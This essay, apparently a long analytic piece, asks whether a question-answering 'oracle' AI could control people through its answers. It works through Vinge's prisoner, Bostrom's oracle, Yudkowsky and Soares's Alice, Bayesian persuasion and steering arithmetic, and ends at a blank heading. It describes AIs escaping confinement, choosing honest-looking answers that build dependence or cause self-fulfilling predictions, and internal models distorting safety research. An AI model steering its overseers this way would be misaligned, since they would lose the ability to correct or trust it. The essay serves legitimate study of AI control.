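# Whether an AI can control humanity through indirect influence, whatever its communication channel

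## Oracle AI and the idea of confining a machine

An oracle AI is a proposed AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. An engineer might ask it which of three bridge designs will stand longest, and people would read the reply and decide whether to build. Versions of the idea go back to the 1980s. Its appeal is that people could learn from a machine far cleverer than they are without letting it run factories or spend money. The main objection, which is nearly as old, is that people ask questions because they mean to act on the answers. A machine that only answers can therefore still change what happens, and if it has aims of its own, it may be able to pursue them through its answers.

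The dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), writing about national strategy, define it in almost the same way, as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A superintelligence would outdo the best chemists at chemistry, the best diplomats at negotiation, and most other professions at their own work, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify.

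A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from what its makers or users want, even if it has no malice. Suppose a hospital trains a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system learns to remove patients from the list. The number falls, which is what the training rewarded, but no patient sees a doctor any sooner. Somebody would notice and correct this fault in a weak system, but it might be harder to correct in a superintelligence, which would pursue the wrong aim with much greater ability.

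Proposals for keeping an Oracle AI safe fall roughly into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do or say. Motivational control shapes what it aims at and, if it succeeds, leaves little need for capability control.

Boxing is the simplest form of capability control. The builders confine the AI so that it can affect the outside world only through a route they have chosen. For example, they might run it on a computer in a locked room with no network connection and a single printer. The printer is then the AI's output channel, the route by which its outputs reach people or other machines. Channels differ in bandwidth, or how much information they can carry. A lamp that shines either red or green carries one bit per answer, while ten printed pages hold about thirty thousand characters, enough for a detailed plan.

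An oracle could be built through either kind of control, although writers often treat "oracle" and "boxed AI" as the same thing. Builders could take a machine with any aims and confine it so that it can only answer questions. Or they could try to make a machine whose only aim is to answer well, and confine it as a precaution. People who defend oracles do not always mean the same kind.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

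*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) compares an oracle with two other designs: a genie, which tries to achieve its owner's wishes, and a sovereign, which acts on its own goals. If a health ministry asked an oracle how to rid the country of malaria, it would get a document. If it ordered a genie to do the job, the genie would hire people, buy nets and drain swamps, then wait for its next order. A sovereign with a general aim, such as improving health, would take up malaria when it judged the time right, without being asked. Existing chatbots that reply only in text have the form of an oracle, but the same model works as a genie once somebody gives it a web browser and tells it to book a flight.

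Armstrong calls genies and sovereigns obviously dangerous and grants that oracles appear more benign. Owners could still use an oracle selfishly or destructively, and some answers might be dangerous no matter who reads them. Armstrong is interested in whether the oracle itself poses a further danger.

The line between an oracle and a genie depends partly on the people around the machine. A ministry that receives a malaria plan from a machine and debates it for a year is using the machine as an oracle. If officials instead carry out whatever the machine proposes, it is in effect a genie acting through them, even though its hardware hasn't changed.

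### Drexler's proposal and Vinge's prisoner

The argument over confinement took its familiar shape in an exchange between K. Eric Drexler and Vernor Vinge. Drexler, an engineer known mainly for his work on nanotechnology, discussed superhuman machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, answered him in a paper for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute.

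*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reports that Drexler, like Vinge, expected superhuman intelligences in the near future and thought them a threat to the human status quo. Drexler held, however, that people could surround such devices with rules or physical confinement, so that "their results can be examined and used safely". An important part of this proposal is that people examine the machine's results before doing anything with them.

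Vinge describes this as I. J. Good's machine "with a dose of caution". In 1965 Good, a British mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected the machine to design better machines, which would then design even better ones. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This proviso looks odd because people would be relying on the machine's advice to learn how to control it.

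Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" and argued this with a thought experiment. A person is locked in a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. Vinge saw little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

At a ratio of a million to one, the prisoner lives through a year in about thirty-two seconds of his jailers' time, and through some nine hundred years during one of their eight-hour shifts. He can consider each sentence he sends for as long as a human scholar might spend on a life's work. But a jailer who takes one minute to read a note and reply keeps him waiting for nearly two years, so he has very little feedback to learn from in all that time. Vinge's case therefore seems weaker than it first looks for plans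 that depend on trial and error with people, and stronger for plans the prisoner can work out from what he already knows.

Vinge recognized that speed is a limited kind of superiority. He called the fast-thinking prisoner "weakly superhuman" and doubted that a thousand years of life as a dog, at any speed, would produce any human insight. "Strong" superhumanity would be a better mind as well as a faster one. The prisoner is therefore meant as the easy case for the jailers, since he is no wiser than they are, yet Vinge thinks he would still get out. Vinge's only support for that conclusion is the reader's sense of what he or she could do in the prisoner's place. Vinge also assumes that the prisoner wants to be free, which is natural for a man in a locked house but would need a separate argument for a machine.

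Vinge had a different objection to the other half of Drexler's proposal, which was to build rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. This objection is about how companies and states behave, and it would hold even if the rules worked perfectly.

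Vinge published two versions of the prisoner passage. Stewart Brand, who guest-edited an issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter, had asked Vinge for a piece on the subject, and Vinge revised the symposium paper for him. In the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape" instead of "helpful advice". Brand's introduction gives no reason for the change. Vinge may have made it only to save space, since he shortened the surrounding paragraph as well.

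The change still matters, because the two phrases describe different failures. A way to escape could be a loose window or a picked lock, which better windows and locks would fix. In the symposium wording, the prisoner gives advice through the channel his masters have provided, they follow it because it looks useful to them, and their actions free him. "Incidentally" suggests that the advice may even be good. The masters may get exactly the help they asked for, along with a consequence that he foresaw and they did not. This is already the argument about indirect influence, in which a mind acts on the world through people who believe they are acting for themselves. Vinge's prisoner still follows the older picture in using his influence to leave the house, but it is not obvious that he needs to. If his masters do what he suggests, he can get many other things while still confined.

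Drexler has not given up his side of the argument. In January 2025, he published the essay "AI Safety Without Trusting AI" in the online newsletter *AI Prospects*. His short answer there to how people can trust entities smarter than themselves is "We don't have to."

### Bostrom's defence of the question-answerer

The name "Oracle AI" seems to come from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, credits him with suggesting it first. In December 2005 he defended the idea on a mailing list, in reply to a contributor named Michael Wilson.

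Wilson thought an oracle would be easier to build than the "friendly" AI that the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was then proposing, but still tremendously dangerous. If you ask it for a plan of action, he wrote, you allow it to optimise reality as far as it can by "using you as intermediary". He called the idea of making an oracle generally available hopelessly naive, and would have accepted one only if it were held in secret by cautious researchers. The danger he saw in asking for plans exists even if the machine has no hidden aims, because a very capable planner fills in many details that the user never specified, and it may have misunderstood what the user wanted.

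In *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) says that he has no settled opinion and that "preferred option" might be too strong a description of his attitude. He argues that it seems easier to specify the goal of answering questions under a few simple constraints than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish it on reflection, which was roughly Yudkowsky's aim. For example, a machine could be told to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, by shuffling electrons in certain circuits and consulting certain sources, and to deliver it as a ten-page printout. If people could also find safe rules against the cruder disasters, such as a machine that converts the universe into computing hardware, they could ask the oracle for cancer drugs or for advice on how to proceed with more ambitious AI. They could also ask about the consequences of various actions before taking any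 of them.

Bostrom concedes that an oracle could be misused, since whoever is allowed to question it would hold great power, and that somebody would have to restrict access. But he points out that every approach has this problem. Whoever controls the first general AI, whether the Pentagon or the United Nations, still has to choose what kind to build, and a person unwise enough to ask an oracle dangerous questions would presumably otherwise build a dangerous AI directly.

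This is a fair reply to the worry about who gets to ask, but a weaker reply to Wilson's remark about the intermediary. Bostrom's constraints limit the time, circuits and sources the machine uses to produce its answer, but not what happens once someone has read the ten pages. For a machine that affects the world only through its readers, those consequences are most of the concern. Bostrom's oracle also differs from Drexler's. Its goal is to answer, so its safety depends on that goal having been specified correctly, whereas Drexler's wall was meant to work for a machine nobody trusts.

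Bostrom and two Oxford colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, later wrote a longer study of how one might control an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) finds that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. It concludes that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". Being safer than an AI with no restrictions at all is a low standard, and the paper says only that an oracle might meet it.

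### Getting out, and getting one's way from inside

Discussions of boxed AI often treat two worries as one, though they call for different remedies. An AI might escape its box, or it might achieve its goals from inside by influencing people.

Escape is an event in which a copy of the AI reaches a computer where it should not be, either through a software flaw or because a guard let it out. Most of the engineering of sealed rooms and isolated hardware is meant to prevent this. The role-played AI-box experiments, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it, also deal with escape. The philosopher David Chalmers has questioned whether a machine in perfectly leakproof confinement would be of any use.

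An oracle can get its way from inside the box without any such event. Suppose a government asks a boxed oracle every year which power stations to build. Each answer is sound, and an honest panel of engineers confirms it. But several plans usually have about equal merit, and the oracle always picks the one that will make the grid harder to run without its advice. After thirty years the grid still works and the box has never leaked, but the government cannot do without the oracle. An investigator could not find the moment when things went wrong, because every question was reasonable and every answer was good.

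Stronger confinement does not prevent this influence, because the answers leave the box through the channel its builders provided. A proof that the hardware is secure would settle the worry about escape but not the worry about the power stations. The two worries can also overlap, as in Vinge's symposium paper, where the prisoner uses his influence from inside to get out.

The power station story assumes a lot. The machine must have such an aim and foresee the effects of its choices on a whole country decades ahead. Its plan must also survive rival advisers, changes of government and growing suspicion. Vinge's prisoner had a much smaller task, with only one house to leave and one set of masters to advise.

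## The argument, and the difference between influence and control

Anyone who wants to argue that question-answering AIs are unsafe needs the assumptions behind the power station story in a general form. There are five:

1. An AI that is worth having changes what people do.
2. It has a choice of outputs, and people act on them without fully understanding them.
3. It foresees the results of its outputs better than those people do.
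4. It prefers outcomes that they would reject.
5. They do not notice what is happening, or they cannot undo the results.

The conclusion is that the AI can control people through any channel they use.

It is hard to deny that a useful AI changes what people do, since nobody would pay for an adviser whose advice never altered a decision. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, goes further and says that an AI must affect people even to interest them, if only because they observe it. People also already routinely ask machines for advice. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) looks at people who take personal questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The chatbots' answers are specific and confident, so users have much less to interpret than people who consulted traditional oracles, whose sayings were ambiguous.

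*AGI Ruin*, an essay Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the premise about understanding with an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century who were shown its design could not work out why the air comes out cold, because the machine exploits laws of physics they didn't know about. A superintelligence's designs might look like that to engineers today. The danger comes when the designer has aims that the user would object to and also knows more than the user about what the design will do. Failing to understand a design isn't dangerous by itself. Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it does so.

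Yudkowsky also argues that nobody can tell from inspecting an AI's output whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a huge world that people know only in part. But the AI doesn't fully know the world its plans depend on either. The premise is only that the AI foresees results better than any human being, and it could do so yet still be wrong most of the time about anything twenty years off.

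An AI can prefer outcomes people would reject even when its goal sounds harmless, though intelligence alone does not guarantee that it will. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) considers question-answering systems whose only goal is to answer correctly. Because people read the answer, it affects the world, and the system has an incentive to affect the world in whatever way makes its answer correct. It might make a self-fulfilling prediction. For example, a system that forecasts a bank run could cause the run and score well for accuracy.

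*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) raises the worry that even an oracle competent in a single field could give answers that are hard to verify and that let it carry out intricate plans without the user's knowledge. How likely that is depends on how well users can check the answers and whether they can still go back once they find out.

### Alice

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combine the first two premises in an example in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the book's website. The AI is allowed to talk only to a person called Alice, through whom its builders hope to get miraculous new technology. Alice will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because the AI is helping her build what no human could build unaided. Yudkowsky and Soares write that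 the AI then in effect has arms and legs, which people just happen to call "Alice".

Suppose she asks for a much better solar cell. The AI tells her which compounds to order, how long to heat them and which readings to report back. She understands each instruction, but she can't see why this sequence should produce a better cell, or whether it will also produce something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI could probably talk even the most paranoid guard into doing its bidding. Readers often take this to be the point of the case, but Yudkowsky and Soares say their point is more general. The AI need not deceive, flatter or threaten Alice, because she is already trying to do what it suggests. An AI so constrained that it affects nothing is "safe but useless", they write, and builders who let it affect the world in order to use it lose that safety.

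That last step seems too quick. Alice has purposes of her own, unlike a pair of arms. She can stop, show the recipe to another chemist, or build one cell and leave it in a locked shed for a year. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) lists several conditions for being in control of anything, and one is that the parts of a system have goals sufficiently aligned with those of whoever is using it. A person's own arm meets this condition, but Alice meets it only while the AI's requests look to her like progress on solar cells. So the builders give up some safety when they let her act, but how much depends on how far the AI can move events through her, and towards what. We need definitions to be more exact.

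### Influence, steering and control in symbols

Let *o* be an output, meaning any answer the AI could give, and *G* an outcome the AI prefers. P(G) is the chance that G happens without the AI. P(G|o) is the chance that G happens if the AI gives output o.

- The AI has influence over G if P(G|o) varies with o, so that at least two of its possible answers give G different chances.
- Its steering gain is the largest value of P(G|o), taken over all the outputs open to it, minus P(G).
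- It has control over G if that largest value is near 1 and stays near 1 when people resist.

Steering means choosing outputs because they make a preferred outcome more likely. The gain is the most an AI could get by steering. An AI with poor foresight would get less, since it would often pick the wrong output.

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), used nearly the same subtraction to measure one person's power over another. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that Jones, a student, will read a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it and the chance doesn't change, asking gives the professor no power over Jones's reading. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, the professor's power is 0.98. Dahl also imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep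 to the right. They would have done so anyway, so his command gives him no power over them. Likewise, an oracle that recommends the bridge its engineers were already going to build gains no power over them, even if they follow its advice exactly.

Dahl asked readers to let him use "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. Doing so in the argument about oracles would hide the main difficulty, which is resistance. Max Weber, quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, defined power as people's ability to realise their will "even against the resistance of others". Chin and colleagues add two requirements for control. Whoever is in control must achieve their goals reliably, which rules out a person who wants to win the lottery and happens to win. The goals must also not be foregone conclusions. Humanity may want the sun to rise tomorrow, and it will rise, but humanity does not control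 the sun.

A tossed coin can have a great deal of influence but no control. Suppose the home side kicks off if the coin lands heads, and let G be the event that the home side kicks off. Then P(G|heads) is 1 and P(G|tails) is 0, so even a superintelligence's answer could not have more influence on who kicks off. But the coin does not choose which way to land. *Understanding Agent Incentives* makes much the same distinction for question-answering systems, between a system's ability to influence the world and its incentive to do so.

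Influence is also always over a particular outcome, and advice can change what everybody does without changing that outcome. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a treasure lies at one of two places and two rivals each choose one place to search. If only one of them picks the right place, that player takes everything, and otherwise they split the treasure. With no advice, each can expect half. An AI that tells one player the location raises that player's expected share to three quarters. If it tells both, they both find the treasure and each gets half, as before. Telling both therefore changes how they search but doesn't help an AI that wants a particular player to come out ahead.

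### Steering that stops short of control

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out an exact case of steering a decision by honest means. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the just verdict and initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. Without further evidence, she always acquits. If the prosecutor's investigation establishes for certain whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts 30 per cent of the time.

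He can do better by choosing what to investigate. His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt in three out of seven cases when the defendant is innocent. Out of a hundred defendants, the evidence points to the guilt of sixty, of whom thirty are guilty and thirty are innocent. When the judge sees such evidence, she thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. She has no reason to prefer acquittal, so in the model she convicts, and the conviction rate rises to 60 per cent.

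The prosecutor reports every result truthfully, as the law requires. The judge reasons without error and knows that he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. He still raises the conviction rate by 60 percentage points over silence and 30 over full disclosure. So a speaker can steer a listener even when the speaker's answers are honest and the listener knows the speaker's aim. An oracle that decides which tests to run, or which considerations to examine, is in much the same position as the prosecutor.

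But he can't get past 60 per cent. The judge's beliefs, averaged over all the possible results of the investigation, must equal the 30 per cent she started with, and she convicts only when she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. At least half of the defendants she convicts must therefore be guilty, and since only 30 in a hundred are, she can convict at most 60. This limit protects a judge who knows exactly how the investigation works, but not people who don't understand how an answer was produced, which is one reason the argument needs the premise about understanding.

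### What each premise contributes

The first premise, that a worthwhile AI changes what people do, therefore establishes influence at most. The example of a city asking an oracle where to build a hospital shows what the other four premises add. If only one site meets the city's conditions, the AI has no choice to make. If three sites are acceptable but the AI can't predict what each would lead to, it can pick one but can't steer the outcome. If it can predict the consequences and wants what the residents want, it is simply a good planner. If it wants something they would reject, but they discover this within a year, before construction starts, they can sell the land and build elsewhere. The AI's preferred outcome survives resistance only if the residents never discover what it wants, or discover it too late to reverse the decision.

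The argument needs all five premises to establish control, and even together they do not quite establish it. An AI may foresee results better than people do, but not well enough to get the result it wants nearly every time. "Any channel" would also include a lamp with two colours, and it may be that neither colour is useful to the AI. A defender of the argument therefore has to give the premises about choice and foresight a strong reading, on which the AI can find an available output that works almost regardless of what people do.

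Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume something close to this. In their model, an oracle chooses among possible outputs, at least one of which eventually leads to its release. They call the assumption deliberately pessimistic and grant that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers. The assumption makes sense for testing safety designs, because a design that holds against an arbitrarily capable oracle should also hold against a weaker one, but it isn't evidence that such an output exists.

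### A hundred decisions

Some arithmetic helps to show which kinds of goal an AI can achieve with small influence. Suppose that a hundred towns must each choose between two designs for a local power grid, and that whichever design more than half of them choose becomes the national standard. The AI prefers one design, and its advice raises each town's chance of choosing that design from 50 to 60 per cent. The ten-point increase and the independence of the towns' decisions are both assumptions.

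The AI has little effect on any one town. Four towns in ten still choose the other design, and an auditor who studied a single town would find nothing odd. But the AI's chance of getting its preferred design chosen in at least 51 towns rises from about 46 per cent to about 97 per cent. In the terms defined above, a steering gain of 0.10 on each decision becomes a gain of about 0.51 on the total.

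Now suppose the AI has a plan that instead needs twenty particular decisions to all go its way. A certain factory must open, then a certain law must pass, and so on. If each has a 60 per cent chance, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.6 to the power of 20, or about 4 in 100,000. That is nearly forty times better than the one in a million chance the AI would have without any influence, but the plan would still almost certainly fail. For even odds of success, the AI would need a chance of nearly 97 per cent at every step.

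| Chance that each decision goes the AI's way | At least 51 of 100 | All 20 of 20 | At least 20 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no influence) | 46% | 1 in a million | 56% |
| 52% | 62% | 2 in a million | 66% |
| 60% | 97% | 37 in a million | 93% |

A small influence can therefore be enough to control totals but not to carry out a long, exact plan. A story about AI in which every event must happen exactly as planned is far less likely than one in which the AI wants only a general trend, such as more reliance on its advice, and can benefit from whichever towns happen to go along.

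The last column of the table shows why this should not be too reassuring. If the AI can retry a failed step or replace it with another, it needs only twenty successes in, say, forty attempts rather than twenty in a row, and it gets them 93 per cent of the time. Chin and colleagues hold that control requires a working loop in which a system senses what has happened, decides what to do next and intervenes again. An oracle can sense only what it learns from its questioners and other permitted sources, and it can intervene only when someone asks it something. Weekly questions about the same project would close the loop fairly well, but with a single question and no follow-up, the AI could not adjust its plan and would again need every step to succeed.

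The row for 52 per cent shows what resistance could do. If a rival adviser wins back eight of the ten points in every town, the AI's chance of a majority falls from 97 to 62 per cent. The AI still has a steering gain of about 16 points, but this is far from control, and even the 97 per cent chance amounted to control only if nobody was going to resist.

Independence is the least realistic assumption here. *LLMs as Oracles* warns that if many people defer to the same few AI systems on similar questions, the companies that provide them gain disproportionate influence over people's values and judgments. Such deference would let one AI advise all hundred towns, as the example requires. It would also make the towns' decisions correlated, as would a national newspaper or a scandal about the AI's preferred design. If each town has a 60 per cent chance of choosing that design, even a correlation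 of 0.1 between any two towns' decisions cuts the chance of a majority from 97 to a little over 70 per cent, because the towns tend to swing together, sometimes against the AI. The same correlation makes the long plan more likely to succeed, since correlated decisions are more likely to all come out the same way.

An AI that fails to achieve its goal may still do damage. If a twenty-step plan fails at step seven, it has already changed six decisions, and the people who made them have to live with the results. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control of what they care about without any AI gaining that control.

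### Whether a confined mind could foresee anything

The argument so far assumes that the AI can predict fairly well how people will respond. Francis Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher, has given a reason to doubt that a confined AI could do this. He was replying to Chalmers, who had suggested that developers create early AIs inside sealed virtual worlds, observe them there, and let as little information as possible leak in or out. *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) argues that intelligence could not arise in such a closed system. Heylighen thinks intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the outside world through sensing and moving, and that superhuman intelligence could emerge only as a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain".

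If he is right, the premise about foresight is doubtful for any AI that has been alone since it was made. A child learns how people react to lies, teasing and requests for money by trying them for years and watching what happens. A mind that had never dealt with anyone might be excellent at geometry and still have no idea which sentence would persuade a planning committee.

Chalmers answered his critics in a second paper, also titled *The Singularity*. He wrote that if embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, they can be built into an AI, and that Heylighen's worry does not apply to an AI in a rich environment. This reply keeps a very intelligent machine possible, but only if the machine is not confined to a sealed world.

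Developers have given it up. Today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing before they answer any user, and people then consult them constantly. An oracle's box restricts what comes out of the machine but need not restrict what went in beforehand, so an AI trained on a large part of what humanity has written can still be an oracle by definition. Chalmers had already argued in his first paper that a far-superhuman AI with access to human texts could easily model much of human psychology, and that anyone who hopes for a leakproof box must therefore keep information from leaking in as well as out.

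Heylighen's objection still applies in part to such models. Written records describe what followed from things people actually said and did, so an AI has to extrapolate when it considers telling a government something no adviser has ever told one. Constant use could also make a model very good at predicting what advice a reader will accept while leaving it much less reliable about where that advice leads, and the argument requires it to be good at both. A planner who asks where to put a hospital reacts to the answer within minutes, but the hospital opens years later, and few people go back to tell the chatbot how it turned out.

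## Whether an AI can be useful while affecting little

A useful AI changes what people do, but it is less clear how much it has to change. If an AI could be useful through a few small, well-contained effects, a misaligned one would have little ability to steer people, and the rest of the argument would hardly matter.

Chalmers asked what perfect confinement would require. His ideal, which he called the leakproof singularity, is a sealed virtual world whose builders write its laws so that nothing an inhabitant does can affect anything outside.

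Chalmers thought that sealing an AI in a virtual world so that no information gets out is "impossible, or at least pointless". To learn anything from the system, its builders have to look at it, and then information passes from the virtual world into theirs and affects them, even if it only changes what they write in a notebook. If they never look, they gain nothing from building it. Chalmers added that the builders would presumably have some way of giving the inhabitants more access. An AI that knew this could tell them about the diseases it would cure if they gave it that access, and he did not expect anyone to resist a mind far above the human level for long.

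That addition concerns escape, and the point about looking doesn't depend on it. The point seems correct, but it shows only that the AI has some effect on the builders. An AI that can change a line in a notebook influences the notebook, but whether it influences anything more important depends on what the builders do after reading the line.

Chalmers thought it was almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence that wanted to get out. But he thought imperfect confinement could still be useful with earlier and weaker systems, and was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. He also recommended going slowly and giving the first systems an aversion to creating successors.

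### Safe but useless

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the dilemma more strongly, claiming that a fully confined AI is safe but useless and that using it gives up the safety. Burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete would stop the AI from affecting anything. Its builders could instead try to lock down its channels, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider a request to invent some new technology a very rich channel already. They think an engineer trying to verify that the invention did only its job would do about as well as one checking an alien machine whose makers had a strong incentive to trick people.

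The first half of their claim is true almost by definition, but the second half does not follow from it. A pharmacy that never opens poisons nobody, but it also cures nobody. An open pharmacy is less safe, but most people would call it reasonably safe if it sold plasters to anyone and morphine only on prescription. The comparison is imperfect because pharmacists know which of their drugs are dangerous, while people questioning a superintelligence might not know which of its answers are.

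Yudkowsky and Soares are considering the use of AI to achieve intellectual feats beyond any human being. For that use the dilemma is close to strict, since the people asking will often be in Alice's position. But people can already do plenty of valuable work slowly. A railway could ask an AI for a new timetable, and its planners could check the result train by train, as they would a colleague's draft. The railway would save some months of the planners' time. How much safety it gives up depends on whether the planners actually check the timetable, which a strict dilemma doesn't account for.

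### A better bulldozer

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in their 2012 study of oracles that an oracle's influence is a matter of degree. Their suggestions include limiting an oracle to narrow technical subjects, of which mathematics is perhaps the purest, and asking for specific answers that people can check and reverse. They contrast asking for a better bulldozer with asking for a new organisation of the world economy.

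It is easy to say what would make a bulldozer better, such as moving more earth per hour or burning less fuel. A manufacturer can build a new model, test it, and return to the old one if it disappoints. But people disagree about what would make the world economy better, and there is no second world economy on which to test a plan for improving it. Once banks, tax offices and a few hundred million employees had reorganized around the plan, nobody could simply restore the previous economy.

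The two questions also require very different amounts of trust. If a good answer gains B and a bad one loses L, asking is worthwhile on average when the chance of a good answer is above L/(B + L). Suppose a good design would gain the manufacturer 50 million dollars and a bad one would lose it 2 million on a prototype. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a good design is above 2/52, or about 4 per cent. For the world economy, suppose a bad answer would do ten times as much harm as a good one would do good. The chance of a good answer would then have to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration. The manufacturer can profit from consulting an oracle it strongly distrusts, which is what Drexler wanted from confinement, but the people reorganising the economy have to be nearly sure of theirs.

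The manufacturer's loss stays at 2 million only if its tests catch the fault. A design that passes every test and then fails in its eighth winter would cost far more and might kill drivers. Even so, a bad bulldozer seems unlikely to give an AI control over humanity, unless perhaps the design included software that ran in every machine sold.

Asking an AI a narrow question does not limit what the AI knows. A system that had learned only mechanics could hardly plan the political effects of a bulldozer it was asked to design. A superintelligence with broader knowledge could design the bulldozer with those effects in mind, even if it had less room to produce them than it would have in a plan for the economy.

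Many small answers can also have a large combined effect. The rules in the 2012 study apply to one question at a time, and a thousand manufacturers, ports and banks could each ask something specific, checkable and reversible. If they all asked the same oracle, its answers together might reorganise much of the world economy without anyone having asked for that. The hundred towns choosing their power grids were in a similar position. Somebody would have to monitor the combined effect, and no single customer has much reason to do so.

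### What people want to ask

The main reply to the case for narrow oracles is that people will want more than bulldozers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly accelerate economic growth and bring about a renaissance of democracy and freedom. A new drug is fairly similar to the bulldozer, since researchers test it on volunteers and doctors can stop prescribing it. But he hopes the same technology will also bring faster growth and a renaissance of democracy, which are much more like the reorganised economy.

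Yudkowsky and Soares add a commercial reason. An AI that can read a customer's email and use the web earns more than one that cannot. They argue that a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would leave control of the future to a more reckless competitor's AI. This resembles Vinge's complaint about building rules into machines. A law binding all competitors could in principle remove this pressure, but it could not make the computers under the concrete useful.

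Current practice supports the reply. Yudkowsky and Soares now find the idea of keeping advanced AI in a box "rather quaint", because developers connect their models to the internet, let them run code, and sell them in products that see people's messages, photographs and calendars. They think this already produces far more interactions than people can effectively monitor. Most leading models therefore work as genies for very many users. Hardly anyone has tried to sell a highly capable oracle with a deliberately narrow channel, so there is little direct evidence of how useful such a system would remain.

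Attempts to isolate AI systems have also sometimes failed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in 2026 both OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic found that test environments thought to be isolated were not.

### Models that stay inside the company

The closest thing to a boxed AI in 2026 is a model that only its developer's staff can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to the article, many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

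OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson responded to the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the main tasks of internal models: doing AI research and engineering, writing training data, evaluating other models, working on safety research and maintaining the systems on which the company runs. In August 2026, Anthropic described a model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release but used "heavily" for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger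 "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE specified that this included data for training AI.

Outputs like these reach the public by several routes, most obviously as code. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Not all of that code comes from unreleased models, but a customer without access to Model 2 may well be using software that Model 2 helped to write.

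When a model writes training examples for its successor, those examples help shape how the successor answers, and the company may later release the successor to everyone. A bias in the examples could therefore affect every later user, none of whom would see them, whereas a bad answer from a public chatbot usually affects only the person who asked. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) warns that an untrustworthy internal model could pass on subtle biases that compound over several generations. It also gives a business reason for keeping strong models internal, since a company gains little by selling competitors a tool that speeds up its own research. So keeping a model secret is not good evidence that its developer is using it cautiously.

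Internal models also affect decisions. If one helps test its successor, its work influences whether the company thinks the successor is fit for release. Charnock and colleagues note that a misaligned model in this position could distort the safety research. Some results go straight to the public. An unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsettled for more than 150 years, and anyone can now build on the result. Internal models are also not fully separated from the outside world. They have sometimes acted on real websites, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

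Keeping a model internal therefore reduces the number of people who read its answers but greatly increases how much each reader can do with them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also judged catastrophic harm from misaligned models less likely to come from outside customers' use than from use inside the company. This judgment is hardly self-serving, since Anthropic keeps its strongest models internal. It is only a comparison, though, and the report rated the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

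### How much an internal model changes

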